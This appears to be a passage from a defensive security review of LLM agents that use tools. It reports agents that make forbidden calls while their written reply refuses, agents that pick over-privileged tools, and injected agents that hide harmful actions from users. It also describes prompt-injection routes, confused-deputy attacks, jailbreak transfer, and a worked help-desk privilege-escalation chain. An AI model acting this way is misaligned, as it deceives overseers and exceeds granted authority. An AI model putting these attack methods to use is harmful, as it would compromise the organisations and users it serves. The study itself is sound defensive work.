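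This makes it unlikely that the wording of the user's request explains the whole gap. But the surrounding instructions still differed, and so did the scoring. A judge model read the chat answers, while a program checked for calls to the relevant functions in the tool conditions. Rodríguez and colleagues accept that these differences could explain part of the gap.

To test the effect of naming a tool, Cartagena and Teixeira wrote some prompts that named one and others that described only the goal. Five of the six models made forbidden calls at similar rates either way, so naming the tool probably didn't cause most of the calls.

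### Refusing and acting in the same run

Conditioned divergence compares two separate runs, but Cartagena and Teixeira looked for a refusal and a forbidden call in the same run. In February 2026 they tested three closed models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and three open-weight ones (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7). Their benchmark has seven improper requests for each of six regulated fields, and most of these requests use known jailbreak techniques. They varied the system prompt and other conditions and collected 17,420 usable runs, including some with legitimate requests.

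A run counts as a "GAP" case if the model attempts a forbidden call but its final reply refuses the request and contains none of the personal data planted in the tools. Among runs that ended in such a refusal, the share with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude with safety instructions in the system prompt to 79.3% for GPT-5.2 with instructions to use tools proactively. With the same instructions as GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7 had the highest share of the open-weight models, 53.2%.

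These percentages measure how often a refusal was misleading, but most failures didn't involve a refusal. With a neutral system prompt, the three open-weight models attempted a forbidden call in 70 to 79% of runs on improper requests, while only 4 to 8% of runs were GAP cases.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports the same contradiction in seven smaller open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model had one tool, which fetched a web page from a supplied address. Across 296 harmful requests, 33.6% of the calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. This figure is a share of calls, while Cartagena and Teixeira's rates are shares of refusals, so the two can't be compared directly. A monitor that treated every refusal as proof that no call was made would have missed about a third of these calls.

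A model that makes a forbidden call and then refuses may have looked something up, realized that the user shouldn't have it, and declined to pass it on. The pattern therefore isn't always a sign of bad intent or even bad judgment. Cartagena and Teixeira recognize this possibility, and their stronger reply is that the call is itself the violation, whatever the model does with the result. They also think such exploration is a less likely explanation because 167 of the 219 GAP cases that occurred despite safety instructions involved exactly one forbidden call. That argument is weak, since one lookup followed by a refusal is what exploration would look like.

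The harm from calling a tool and then refusing depends on the tool. If the help-desk agent reads a ticket before deciding that it can't help, it does little harm, and it may need the ticket to decide. But if it has already reset a password or changed a group, refusing doesn't undo the change. Nawal and colleagues tested a tool that could only read pages, so their results are easier to explain innocently than results from a password-reset tool would be.

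One of Cartagena and Teixeira's transcripts shows another way for a model to justify a call. In its written reasoning, Claude identified a jailbreak attempt and decided not to go along with it. It then requested four production credentials, reasoning that the tools' access controls would determine whether the user was entitled to them. The controls blocked the requests in that run, but the help desk's directory would allow them because it checks only the service account's rights.

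### What happens inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also examined whether tools interfere with refusal internally. They computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts and measured how strongly each prompt's activations pointed along it just before the model began to respond. This refusal signal was weaker with tools than in chat in every model except Llama. In all five models, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe run has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

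To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it during tool runs to its value for the matched chat prompt. This eliminated 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. If the weaker signal were the only cause, the reset should have eliminated nearly all of them. It did eliminate 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had only about 40 unsafe runs to start with.

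Most of the improvement came from the models making no call. When they still made one, it was unsafe 80 to 96% of the time. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than which action it chooses. In Qwen, strengthening the signal further, to the highest setting that kept the output coherent, reduced unsafe calls from 54 to 24% of harmful requests, but it also reduced tool use on benign requests from 66 to 48%.

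So the weakened signal is part of the cause in these models, but the experiment doesn't show how much refusal as a whole contributes, because it restored only one direction at one layer and refusal has several components. The direction may also have represented refusal poorly. Removing a refusal direction should make a model refuse less in chat, yet Qwen and Gemma refused more. The results for Llama are especially uncertain, because its unsafe rate before any intervention was 29% in the main benchmark and 61% in the restoration test.

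Rodríguez and colleagues found that adding tools shifts a model's activations in many directions, and that the shift along the direction associated with harm was no larger than along random ones. The weakening that Gupta and colleagues observed could instead be a side effect of a general change in context.

Information about harm also remained available when tools were present, since a direction computed from chat prompts still separated harmful from benign requests with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. In chat, models often refused even when this harm signal was fairly weak, but with tools they tended to refuse only when it was much stronger. The difference was largest among the third of requests with the weakest harm signals, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat.

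In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between how models judge an action and whether they choose it. In their scenarios, which are closer to help-desk work than most, a written policy forbids something the tools could do, for instance because an approval is missing or the request exceeds someone's authorization. They asked three open-weight models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, either to judge the action or to choose what to do next. Qwen correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it in 16 of 60 test scenarios. Mistral did so in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

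They then altered the models' activations. A change that pushed a model's judgment towards blocking shifted its choice of action only 1.0 to 3.6% as much as a change derived from the choice itself. They measured choice as a preference calculated from the model's probabilities for a few candidate actions, not from calls that a harness ran. The result is still evidence against the idea that a model makes forbidden calls only because it fails to recognize them as forbidden.

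Refusal and action are still linked, but the link varies greatly between models. Nawal and colleagues computed a text-refusal direction with the tool removed, then shifted the models' activations along it at the tool-call decision point. Compared with an equal shift in a random direction, this reduced calls by 71.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo 12B, 33.3 in Hermes-3 8B and 5.8 in Llama-3.1 8B, but increased them by 11.9 points in Qwen2.5 7B. The other three models gave no clear result. The sizes of these effects are exploratory because the researchers chose the strength of the shift separately for each model, but the increase in Qwen2.5 is inconsistent with a single mechanism that works the same way in every model.

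Training some of these models on written refusals alone also reduced their harmful calls, which is further evidence that written refusals and tool calls are partly connected. The evidence fits a weaker version of the dual pathway hypothesis, in which a model can recognize a harmful request, but this recognition doesn't reliably control its calls. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell whether this unreliability arises in initial training, instruction training, safety training or training to use tools.

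### Safety instructions in the system prompt

Chen and colleagues could barely change a model's choices by altering its internal judgment, but they changed them a lot by writing the verdict "BLOCK" into its input. This gives some hope that adding safety instructions to the system prompt could reduce forbidden calls.

Gupta and colleagues tested system prompts that were neutral, contained explicit safety reminders, or encouraged tool use. The table shows conditioned divergence for each kind, without the jailbreak-style pressure.

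| Model | Neutral | Safety reminders | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Safety reminders reduced divergence in every model, sharply in Gemma but hardly at all in Mistral. Cartagena and Teixeira's more specific instructions told the model to verify that an action was authorized before calling a tool, and to explain its reasons when it couldn't comply. The share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 30% to 64% for Kimi, from 23% to 60% for GLM and from 21% to 38% for DeepSeek.

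Nawal and colleagues combined a safety warning with a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls. Harmful calls fell by an average of 14.2 percentage points across six models, but the effect ranged from a fall of 35.8 points in Hermes-3 to a rise of 2.4 in Qwen2.5. Safety instructions are easy to add and usually help, so the help desk should use them. It would have to test them on its own model, and even then an employee's request could produce a forbidden group change.

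Some of the apparent improvement comes from models using tools less. With safety instructions, GLM made no tool call in 53% of runs, up from 14%. Among runs where it did call a tool, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 11% to 15%. DeepSeek used tools less when instructed to use them proactively, for reasons Cartagena and Teixeira could not identify, and its share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%.

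Comparisons between models have the same problem. Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs with a neutral prompt, far more than any other model, but it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, it avoided forbidden calls only 24% of the time, compared with 11 to 15% for the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools.

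That conclusion goes a little too far. Making no call is often the right response to an improper request, and looking only at runs with a call discards the cases the model got right. A model's behavior on legitimate requests helps show whether it is cautious or just reluctant to call tools. Command R's low divergence looks less impressive on this test. It called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

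Nawal and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, by giving each model the same web address with either a harmful task or a request for a summary. The models fetched the page for 95 to 100% of the summaries and 8 to 90% of the harmful tasks. They could clearly use the tool, so they must have been responding to the task when they didn't fetch the page. But Mistral 7B, which fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful tasks, still gave a harmful answer in 64.5% of the cases where it made no call. For the help desk, a harmful answer without a call is a much smaller problem than a harmful call, because it can't change anyone's password.

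### What a forbidden call would do in practice

A forbidden call in these benchmarks isn't necessarily a successful escalation, and a real system could be safer than either benchmark suggests. Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls without running them. The patient number Gemma invented might not have matched any patient, and in another of their transcripts Llama entered "client_id" as the client number, which a real database would probably reject. Cartagena and Teixeira's simulated tools did return data, but they gave all of it to any caller, with no login or permission check.

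These benchmarks could also understate the danger, because they judge calls one at a time. Cartagena and Teixeira allowed up to ten turns per interaction but checked each call separately, so a harmful sequence of permitted calls would have passed as safe. Gupta and colleagues stopped after the model's first response, before a tool result could give it new information or an attacker's instructions.

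## How outside text gains control of an agent's tools

In most tests of whether refusals carry over to tool calls, the user makes the improper request. But an agent also reads text written by other people. The help-desk agent reads tickets, some of which began as emails from strangers, and wiki pages that many employees can edit. Any of this text can influence the next tool call.

### Five routes to a tool call

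Ji and colleagues list five routes by which an attacker's text can lead to an unauthorized action. They derive the list from their formal model by going through all of an agent's inputs and outputs. An agent takes in users' queries, tool results and documents retrieved from a database. In a system with several agents, it may also send messages to the others, and some of those agents may come from untrusted third parties.

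A dishonest user can put the attack in his own query to exploit rights that the agent has and he lacks. The Decoder shows a case from a 2025 competition in which an agent pulled up another patient's record without permission. Such an attack breaks the boundary between users. That boundary fails easily at the help desk, because one service account acts for every employee.

Tool results can contain text written by outsiders. For example, a stranger emails the help desk, and the ticket tool returns his email to an agent whose service account can reset passwords. The only safeguard against the stranger using that access is the model treating his email as data rather than instructions, which it doesn't do reliably.

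Attackers can also plant instructions in documents that an agent retrieves later. Many agents search a database for passages related to the user's question and add them to the context. Anyone who can edit the database can insert instructions, which may stay there for weeks until someone asks a question that retrieves them. The agent then reads them while acting for that person. A company may let hundreds of employees edit a wiki without meaning to let them direct the agent that searches it, but the agent's context doesn't separate the two permissions.

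Ji and colleagues measured how often planted text succeeded against an agent with no defenses. On InjecAgent, a public benchmark, text in a tool result led to a harmful tool call in 7 to 22% of cases, depending on the type of harm, and to the theft of private data in 43 to 46%. When they delivered the harmful-call attacks through retrieved documents instead, the success rate rose to between 50 and 80%. This increase may reflect how this agent presented documents to the model, so it doesn't show that documents are always the more dangerous route. On AgentDojo, a more realistic benchmark of attacks through tool results, the success rate ranged from 10% for travel tasks to 84% for tasks in the messaging program Slack.

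Outside text can also reach an agent's tools through messages from another agent. Suppose the company splits its help desk between one agent that reads tickets and another that changes accounts. The ticket agent has no reset tool, but it can request a reset from the account agent, which has the authority to perform one. A stranger's email may influence that request, so separate tool lists give little protection if the account agent carries out whatever the ticket agent requests.

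A third-party agent can be malicious from the start. Its developer writes its system prompt, which the person installing it may never see. The agent can use whatever tools the system gives it and send requests to agents that have more tools. In this case, the failure happens at installation, when the system starts to trust the new agent as much as its existing agents.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated both multi-agent routes in a framework called AIOS-AutoGen. They installed a search agent with hidden instructions from its supposed developer. The agent had no tool for unlocking doors, but when the user ran a search, it sent a trusted smart-lock agent a request to unlock the front door, and the lock agent unlocked it. A search agent without hidden instructions did the same after reading planted text. These case studies show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would work.

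The list also holds only if the tools come from a trusted source. A tampered tool could misuse its access directly, without persuading the model of anything.

### The guest and the front door

Ji and colleagues show what makes an agent a confused deputy with the example of a smart-home agent that serves an owner and her guests. Guests can leave messages, but only the owner may have the agent open the front door or grant someone access to it.

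A guest wants to open a door but isn't allowed to. The agent is allowed to, so the guest writes text for it to read while it is working for the owner. If the attack succeeds, the agent opens the door. The lock works as designed, because the command came from an agent with permission to give it. The agent is a confused deputy because the guest got it to use the owner's authority for him, without stealing a key or logging in as the owner. Ji and colleagues reserve that term for attacks through messages between agents, but the guest's attack has the same structure.

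Researchers tried versions of this attack on three systems with defenses, including SecAlign and IsolateGPT. SecAlign fine-tunes a model to resist injections, but opening the door was still highly feasible when the researchers joined the guest's text to the owner's request to read her messages. IsolateGPT keeps tools in separate compartments, but a poisoned document still caused the agent to open the door, partly because the isolation didn't extend to the component that plans the work.

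The attack on CaMeL gave the wrong person access to a house using only tool calls the owner had requested. CaMeL decides the order of tool calls from the user's request alone, before outside text can interfere. The owner asked the agent to grant access to her daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. The agent read the message and then granted access, as planned, but the attacker's text had changed which ID it used.

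### The instruction hierarchy

Model developers try to prevent such attacks with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text so that a model knows which instruction to follow when two conflict. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, credit Wallace and colleagues with formalizing it in 2024. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) writes the ranking as

system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

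where ≻ means "outranks" and history is the earlier conversation. If the help desk's system prompt forbids changes to the administrators group, that rule outranks an employee's request for one. The employee's request in turn outranks a sentence in an email that the ticket tool returned.

Some providers publish their rankings of how much authority each source of text has. According to *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's ranking gives tool output no authority by default, while Anthropic's is explicitly not strict. Providers then train their models to follow the ranking. The paper argues that ordinary training conversations also reinforce it, because models in them nearly always obey the system message.

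The ranking only helps once the model has recognized something as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* points out that the same tool result can be plain data in one context and contain an instruction in another. This makes the ranking hard to apply at a help desk, where the agent's job is to do what tickets ask. Tickets arrive as tool results, which rank lowest, but an agent that ignored every request in them would be useless. It has to work out which requests the sender is entitled to make, which the ranking doesn't specify.

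Like refusal, the hierarchy is a learned tendency, and no permission check enforces it. The harness labels each message with a role, and training makes the model more likely to follow instructions from some roles than from others. If the model follows a tool result over the system prompt, the resulting tool call is still valid, and the harness will run it.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, measured how weak this tendency can be. They gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, most of them about harmless matters. In one task, five sources each gave a different instruction for capitalizing field names, and a program checked which one the model had followed. When the operator's instruction came first, in the system message, and a later instruction contradicted it, Qwen 3 models followed the operator in 6 to 17% of the replies that followed either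 instruction. The figure was 12 to 42% for Qwen 3.5 models, and 63 and 76% for the two gpt-oss models. Counting replies that followed neither instruction lowers the larger gpt-oss model's figure from 76 to 51%.

The gpt-oss developers trained their models to prioritize system messages over user messages, which probably explains some of the difference between the model families, although their chat formats also differ. In some models, user instructions had only a modest advantage over tool results. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 14B followed the user's instructions in 53% of conflicts between the two.

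Putting a policy in the system message could weaken it. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the operator's policy over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was in the system message than when the same text, labeled as the operator's, came first in a user message. The difference was 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with reasoning on or off. Laddha and colleagues note that these chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message, so the policy's position relative to them may be the cause. The models mentioned or hedged about a conflict in at most 2.9% of replies, so an employee would rarely learn that the agent had dropped an instruction.

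Most of these instructions were single lines, and none was a real attack. McCauley and colleagues, who work for the security company HiddenLayer, ran a test closer to a real attack, with 32 model configurations and 2,323 conflicts between instructions, some of them planted in emails, web pages or support tickets. On average, models followed the system's rules over the user's instructions in 84.6% of cases, but kept to the user's task over planted text in only 69.6%. Open-weight models kept to the user's task over planted text in 55.5% of cases on average, and closed models in 79.3%.

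Individual models differed widely from those averages. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, resisted planted text in 93% of cases, while Qwen 3 235B did so in 5.4%. Adding a detailed warning about injections to the system prompt raised the average resistance rate from 63.4% to 76.2%, but barely changed Qwen's. The choice of upstream model may therefore protect the help desk more than anything its engineers write in the prompt.

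*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found similar variety among eight models. Some favored the system message, some favored the user, and for others the role made no difference. Llama-3.1 8B usually followed the user and complied with the system message in only 13% of conflicts. Altering its activations raised that to 53%. The priority a model gives to system messages over user messages, like refusal, therefore seems to depend partly on internal signals that someone with the weights can change. The activation experiment covered only this model and four kinds of conflict.

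A model that followed the ranking perfectly would still need correct labels, but He and colleagues found that harnesses can lose information about where text came from and give it a user's authority.

### A public competition

In March 2026, Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, published results from an indirect prompt injection competition it had designed with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. Dziemian (2026) describes the competition for the company in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. Over three weeks, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, which included email assistants, shopping bots, coding agents and agents that operate a computer. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user.

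Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and succeeded against every model at least once. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was among the most capable models available at the time, so capability did not reliably predict resistance. Within the Claude family, though, the more capable models resisted better, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus.

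Dziemian warns that a 0.5% success rate is still serious for an agent that processes thousands of outside inputs a day. This slightly overstates the problem, because the rate applies to attempted attacks and most emails aren't attacks. A persistent attacker is the greater worry. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 malicious tickets would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, 20 tickets would give an 83% chance. In the competition, successes kept coming at a roughly constant rate.

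The rates could be too high for a real help desk because participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which an outsider sending an email normally can't. They could also be too low because the scoring ignored cases in which the agent took the harmful action and told the user about it. If the agent resets a password for a stranger and then reports it, the stranger may already be in the account.

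The organizers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81% of the time, although there were only 44 such attacks. Attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same asymmetry and suggests that some widely effective attacks exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. An attacker may therefore be able to hijack an agent built on an open-weight model by reusing an attack that works on a stronger model.

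Gray Swan released 95 successful attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, reasoning that they were safe to publish because none had worked on a closed model. That protects companies that use closed models but exposes any company with an agent built on this Qwen model, because anyone can now download attacks that have already worked on it.

Newer models may resist these attacks better. Gemini 3 Pro was much more resistant than Gemini 2.5 Pro when the organizers reran the attacks, and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction in McCauley and colleagues' benchmark. But that benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, while the competitors could keep changing theirs until one worked.

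### When a known jailbreak matters

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes jailbreaks and injections as failures of the same hierarchy. In a jailbreak, a user's instruction overrides the system's instruction to be safe, and in an injection, a tool result overrides the user's instruction. This account leaves out refusals that a model has learned in training and makes even without a system message.

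For planted text to cause a forbidden call, the model has to treat the text as an instruction and then not refuse it. Let f be the probability that it treats the text as an instruction, and r the probability that it then withholds the call because the request looks improper. The probability of the call is

p = f(1 − r)

Suppose f is 30% at the help desk. A planted request to reset a password looks routine, so r is close to zero and the attack works about 30% of the time. A planted request to make a stranger an administrator looks much worse, and if r is 90%, it works 3% of the time. A jailbreak that lowered r to 20% would raise that success rate to 24%, but it would barely affect the password reset, which the model already rarely refuses.

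In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026), the planted requests were for routine office chores, such as canceling a meeting or adding someone to a chat channel. The agents used procedures they had written from experience. Some of these procedures were meant to apply only when the user had asked for such requests to be handled, but their steps never checked for this, and the agent followed them without the user's authorization.

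The attack on CaMeL gave a model even less reason to refuse, since the owner had asked the agent to grant someone access. A similar attack on the help desk might change the name in a manager's legitimate request to add a new employee to the payroll group. Better refusal training wouldn't stop this attack, because the agent should carry out the manager's request. The agent needs to get the name from a source the attacker can't alter.

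A known jailbreak matters when the model would otherwise refuse a planted request. Some evidence suggests that models resist planted requests for actions more than other planted text. In McCauley and colleagues' benchmark, models resisted unauthorized tool actions in 78% of cases but changes to a reply's format in only 50%. They resisted requests to close other people's support tickets in 94%. If some of that resistance comes from refusal training, a jailbreak found on the upstream model could weaken it.

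An employee who types to the agent directly has an easier task than an outsider, since the agent already treats the employee's messages as instructions. The outsider must first get the agent to treat his text as an instruction, and a jailbreak might help or hurt his chances. Its odd wording could make an email look suspicious. But one attack template in the competition got models to treat planted text as system-level commands, which could both raise f and lower r. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

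It is not known how well the jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning would work from inside a ticket. Tan and colleagues gave their prompts to the model directly. The same prompt in a tool result would have lower priority than a user's message, so their transfer rates apply more closely to a dishonest employee than to a stranger sending email.

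## How permitted tool calls combine into unauthorized access

Most of the tests so far checked for a single forbidden call. But permitted calls can also combine to give unauthorized access, as when the help-desk agent resets a password and then reveals it to the wrong person. Each request in such a sequence can look harmless, so the model may have no reason to refuse any of them.

### Tools as a graph

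A tool call needs certain things before it can run, and it produces things that later calls can use. A password reset needs a username and produces a new password. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes each tool t as a contract:

t = (d, R, E, c, ρ, α)

Here d is the tool's description, R is what it requires, E is what it produces, c is an optional cost and ρ is a risk level. The last item, α, lists the authorizations needed before the agent can access a risky tool. For the group-change tool, R is a username and a group, E is the new membership, and α could be the group owner's approval.

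When one tool produces what another requires, the two form a path. An ordinary graph can't represent these paths well because each link joins only two items, and a call often needs several things at once. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) therefore uses a hypergraph H = (V, F). V is the set of items someone could have, such as data, rights and approvals. F is a set of rules (S, T), where anyone who has everything in S can get everything in T.

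If an attacker starts with the items in A, everything he could eventually reach is the closure of A, written cl(A). It is the smallest set C that satisfies two conditions:

A ⊆ C, and for every rule (S, T) in F, if S ⊆ C then T ⊆ C

To compute the closure of A, an engineer starts with A, applies every rule whose requirements are already in the set, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. Escalation is possible if the closure of what an employee starts with contains something the employee isn't entitled to.

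The graph can also include a model's weaknesses. *ATAG* (2025) extends MulVAL, a program for generating attack graphs, to applications built from AI agents. One of its rules marks an agent as vulnerable to prompt injection if the agent takes outside input, its model has a weakness that can lead to a jailbreak, and nothing sanitizes the input. The rule treats the weakness as present or absent. For a fine-tuned model, a probability would be more accurate, since only some jailbreaks carry over from the upstream model.

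### From a ticket to the payroll group

Suppose the engineers have added a check to the help desk, so that the harness changes the payroll group only if the group's owner, a manager, has approved the change from her own account. An ordinary employee wants to read the payroll files, but he can't change groups or approve his own request. He can open a ticket, so he opens one saying that the group's owner has locked herself out and that he is helping her.

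| Step | Needs | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki search by the agent | An open ticket | The owner's username |
| Password reset by the agent | An open ticket and the owner's username | A new password for the owner's account |
| Ticket reply by the agent | An open ticket and the new password | The employee's ability to log in as the owner |
| Login by the employee | The ability to log in as the owner | An approval from the owner's account |
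| Group change by the agent | An open ticket and an approval | The employee's membership of the payroll group |

The employee starts with only an open ticket. The first pass through the rules adds the owner's username, the second adds the new password, and after five passes the closure contains the employee's membership of the payroll group. The service account was authorized to make all four of the agent's calls. The approval check also worked as designed, because the approval came from the owner's account. The employee still obtained a group change that he couldn't make himself and that the owner never agreed to.

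One of the five steps, the employee's login, isn't a tool call. An engineer who drew the graph from the list of tools would leave it out, and the closure would end with the disclosed password. A useful graph therefore has to include what people can do with the agent's replies. Listing the owner's approval in α doesn't solve the problem if the harness checks only that an approval exists and not who was using the account.

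The closure shows only what could happen. The model might refuse to reset a manager's password at someone else's request, or send the new password to the manager instead. But if the graph is complete, nothing outside the closure can happen, whatever the model does.

Dividing the tools between two agents doesn't necessarily break the chain. In an ordinary graph it would be enough to check each agent separately, because

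cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)

When every rule has a single requirement, anything reachable from the combined set traces back through single links to one starting item in A or B. A rule with several requirements may need items from both. Suppose adding the employee to the payroll group requires both the owner's approval and the ability to change groups. If one agent can only obtain the approval and another can only change groups, they can add the employee together but not separately.

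Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general result that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and believes this is the first formal proof. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and a lock that needs two keys works on the same principle. But it means that a company that reviews its agents one at a time would have to compute the closure again whenever it connected two of them.

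### Excess rights, combined permissions and software flaws

The same unauthorized group change could have three different causes, and each needs a different remedy.

One weakness is an over-privileged account, which breaks the rule of least privilege. Before the engineers added the approval check, the agent could put anyone in the payroll group with one call. If help-desk work never includes changes to that group, the company can remove the right. It shouldn't count on the model to leave excess rights unused. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks that a low-privilege tool could handle, and most chose a more powerful tool in a noticeable share of cases.

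Permissions that each have a legitimate use can also combine to leak data. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call one form of this "permission laundering". In their example, someone asks an agent for an executive summary. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the summary to a distribution list. It has permission for every call, but the salaries should never leave the company. The information gets past that restriction because the agent has rewritten it.

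The researchers tested five models on 56 adversarial tasks, some of which used these combinations. An attack counted as successful if restricted data reached a destination where the policy prohibited it, or was used to authorize an action there. With no added defense, the attack success rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. The rate for Qwen 3.5 was 53.0%.

The salary example sends data out of the company, while the help-desk chain builds up access one step at a time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* calls this buildup "capability creep" and notes that the attack needs no software vulnerability, so there may be nothing for a vendor to patch.

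A software flaw allows actions that a program's own rules forbid. If the ticket system had a bug that let an employee send messages under a manager's name, he could forge the approval without resetting her password. Fixing that bug would stop this forgery no matter which model the company used, but it would not stop the chain that resets her password.

Whether an agent has excessive rights or a dangerous combination of legitimate ones depends on what the company wants it to do. If only a person may reset managers' passwords, the agent's right to reset them is excessive. If the help desk is supposed to reset them, the right is legitimate, and the problem is that the agent can send the new password to someone else.

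Vulnerable combinations seem to be common in real software. Jiang and colleagues cite ChainFuzzer, a testing tool whose developers reported 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of 20 agent applications. That count is weak evidence of how often a model would carry out the steps of an attack.

### The chance of completing a chain

Some invented numbers show how the chances add up. Suppose each of the agent's four calls in the help-desk chain succeeds with probability 0.6, and the employee's login always works. The whole chain then succeeds with probability

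0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

If the employee can make ten independent tries, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.6⁴)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

If a chain has four independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time, the whole chain has a 41% chance of succeeding in one try and a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Raising each step's chance from 60% to 80% makes the chain about three times as likely to succeed in one try. A jailbreak that helped only a little at each step could therefore make a large difference.

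Whether these calculations are correct depends on what the 0.6 means. If it is the chance that a step succeeds once all the earlier steps have succeeded, multiplying is always correct. If the engineers tested each step separately, multiplying is correct only if the steps are independent. If they aren't, four steps that each succeed 60% of the time could all succeed together anywhere from 0 to 60% of the time. At 80% per step, the range is 20 to 80%. All four steps succeed together 80% of the time if they fail on the same tries, and 20% of the time if each fails on a different 20% of tries.

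Completing one step could make an agent more or less likely to complete the next. A jailbreak stays in the context, so a model that complied with one request may be more likely to comply with another. But after resetting a manager's password, the model might be more likely to refuse a request to reveal the new one. A failed step can also increase the risk. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* found that after a tool failed, many agents moved quickly to broader and more powerful tools instead of trying another low-privilege one.

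Repeated tries are rarely independent. Suppose that half of all help-desk agents have a prompt that always stops the chain, and the other half allow it 26% of the time. The average success rate is 13%, but the chance of at least one success in ten tries against a randomly chosen agent is 48%, compared with 75% if the tries were independent. If the model always gives the same response to the same ticket, sending that ticket ten times leaves the chance at 13%. An employee who learns from each reply could succeed more often than with independent tries.

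Dependence is more worrying when many companies use the same upstream model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that shared exposure undermines the usual assumption that failures are independent. Suppose an attacker tries a chain once at each of ten companies, with a 13% chance of success each time. The expected number of successes is 1.3 whether or not the outcomes are related. But the chance that all ten attempts succeed rises from about one in 750 million if they are independent to 13% if they always succeed or fail together.

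### STAC's harmless steps

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of tool calls that look harmless one at a time but cause harm together. In one case, an agent compresses a document to save space, deletes the original as a duplicate, and then clears out old archives, which destroys the only copy. The study includes 483 cases with two to six target calls each, in simulated settings such as banking, travel and office work. The cases cover ten kinds of failure, and many aren't privilege escalation, since a person who asks the agent to delete a document may be authorized to delete it.

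The tests covered two closed models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) and six open-weight models (Qwen3 32B, Llama-3.1 405B, Llama-3.3 70B, Mistral Large, Mistral Small and Magistral Small). The final attack success rate averaged 91.2% and was above 90% for every model except Magistral Small, at 77.8%. Magistral Small rarely refused, so its failures seem to have come mostly from lack of ability.

GPT-4.1 set the harmful goals, wrote the attacker's messages to the agent, and acted as the judge. After each of the attacker's messages, it rated progress toward the goal from −3 to 3, and only a 3 counted as success. Li and colleagues argue that using the same model made the scoring more consistent, but the judge could also have shared the attacker's mistakes about what counted as success. They leave checks by people and other models to future work.

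The 91.2% figure covers only the last step in the multiplication above and assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. The researchers wrote the earlier messages, calls and results in advance and gave them to each agent as its own history. The attacker then had up to three messages to get the agent to make the last call. An agent would probably make most of the earlier calls, since they look harmless, but the study didn't measure how often.

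Li and colleagues reply that a real attacker could invent such a history, for example in a system that accepts old message logs as context. That may be true of some systems, but an employee who can only write tickets would have to get the agent to carry out every step.

The history also mattered less than the headline figure suggests. On a subset of 390 cases, the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time with the history and 72.8% with a single message and no history, so one request was usually enough. Some of the gap between the two rates may have come from the extra messages rather than the history.

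Each additional message was less effective than the last. Against GPT-4.1, the success rate was 87.4% after one message, 92.5% after two and 93.4% after three. If the messages had been independent tries, the rate after three would have been 99.8%. The second message worked in about 40% of the remaining cases and the third in only 12%, so an agent that resisted at first was likely to keep resisting.

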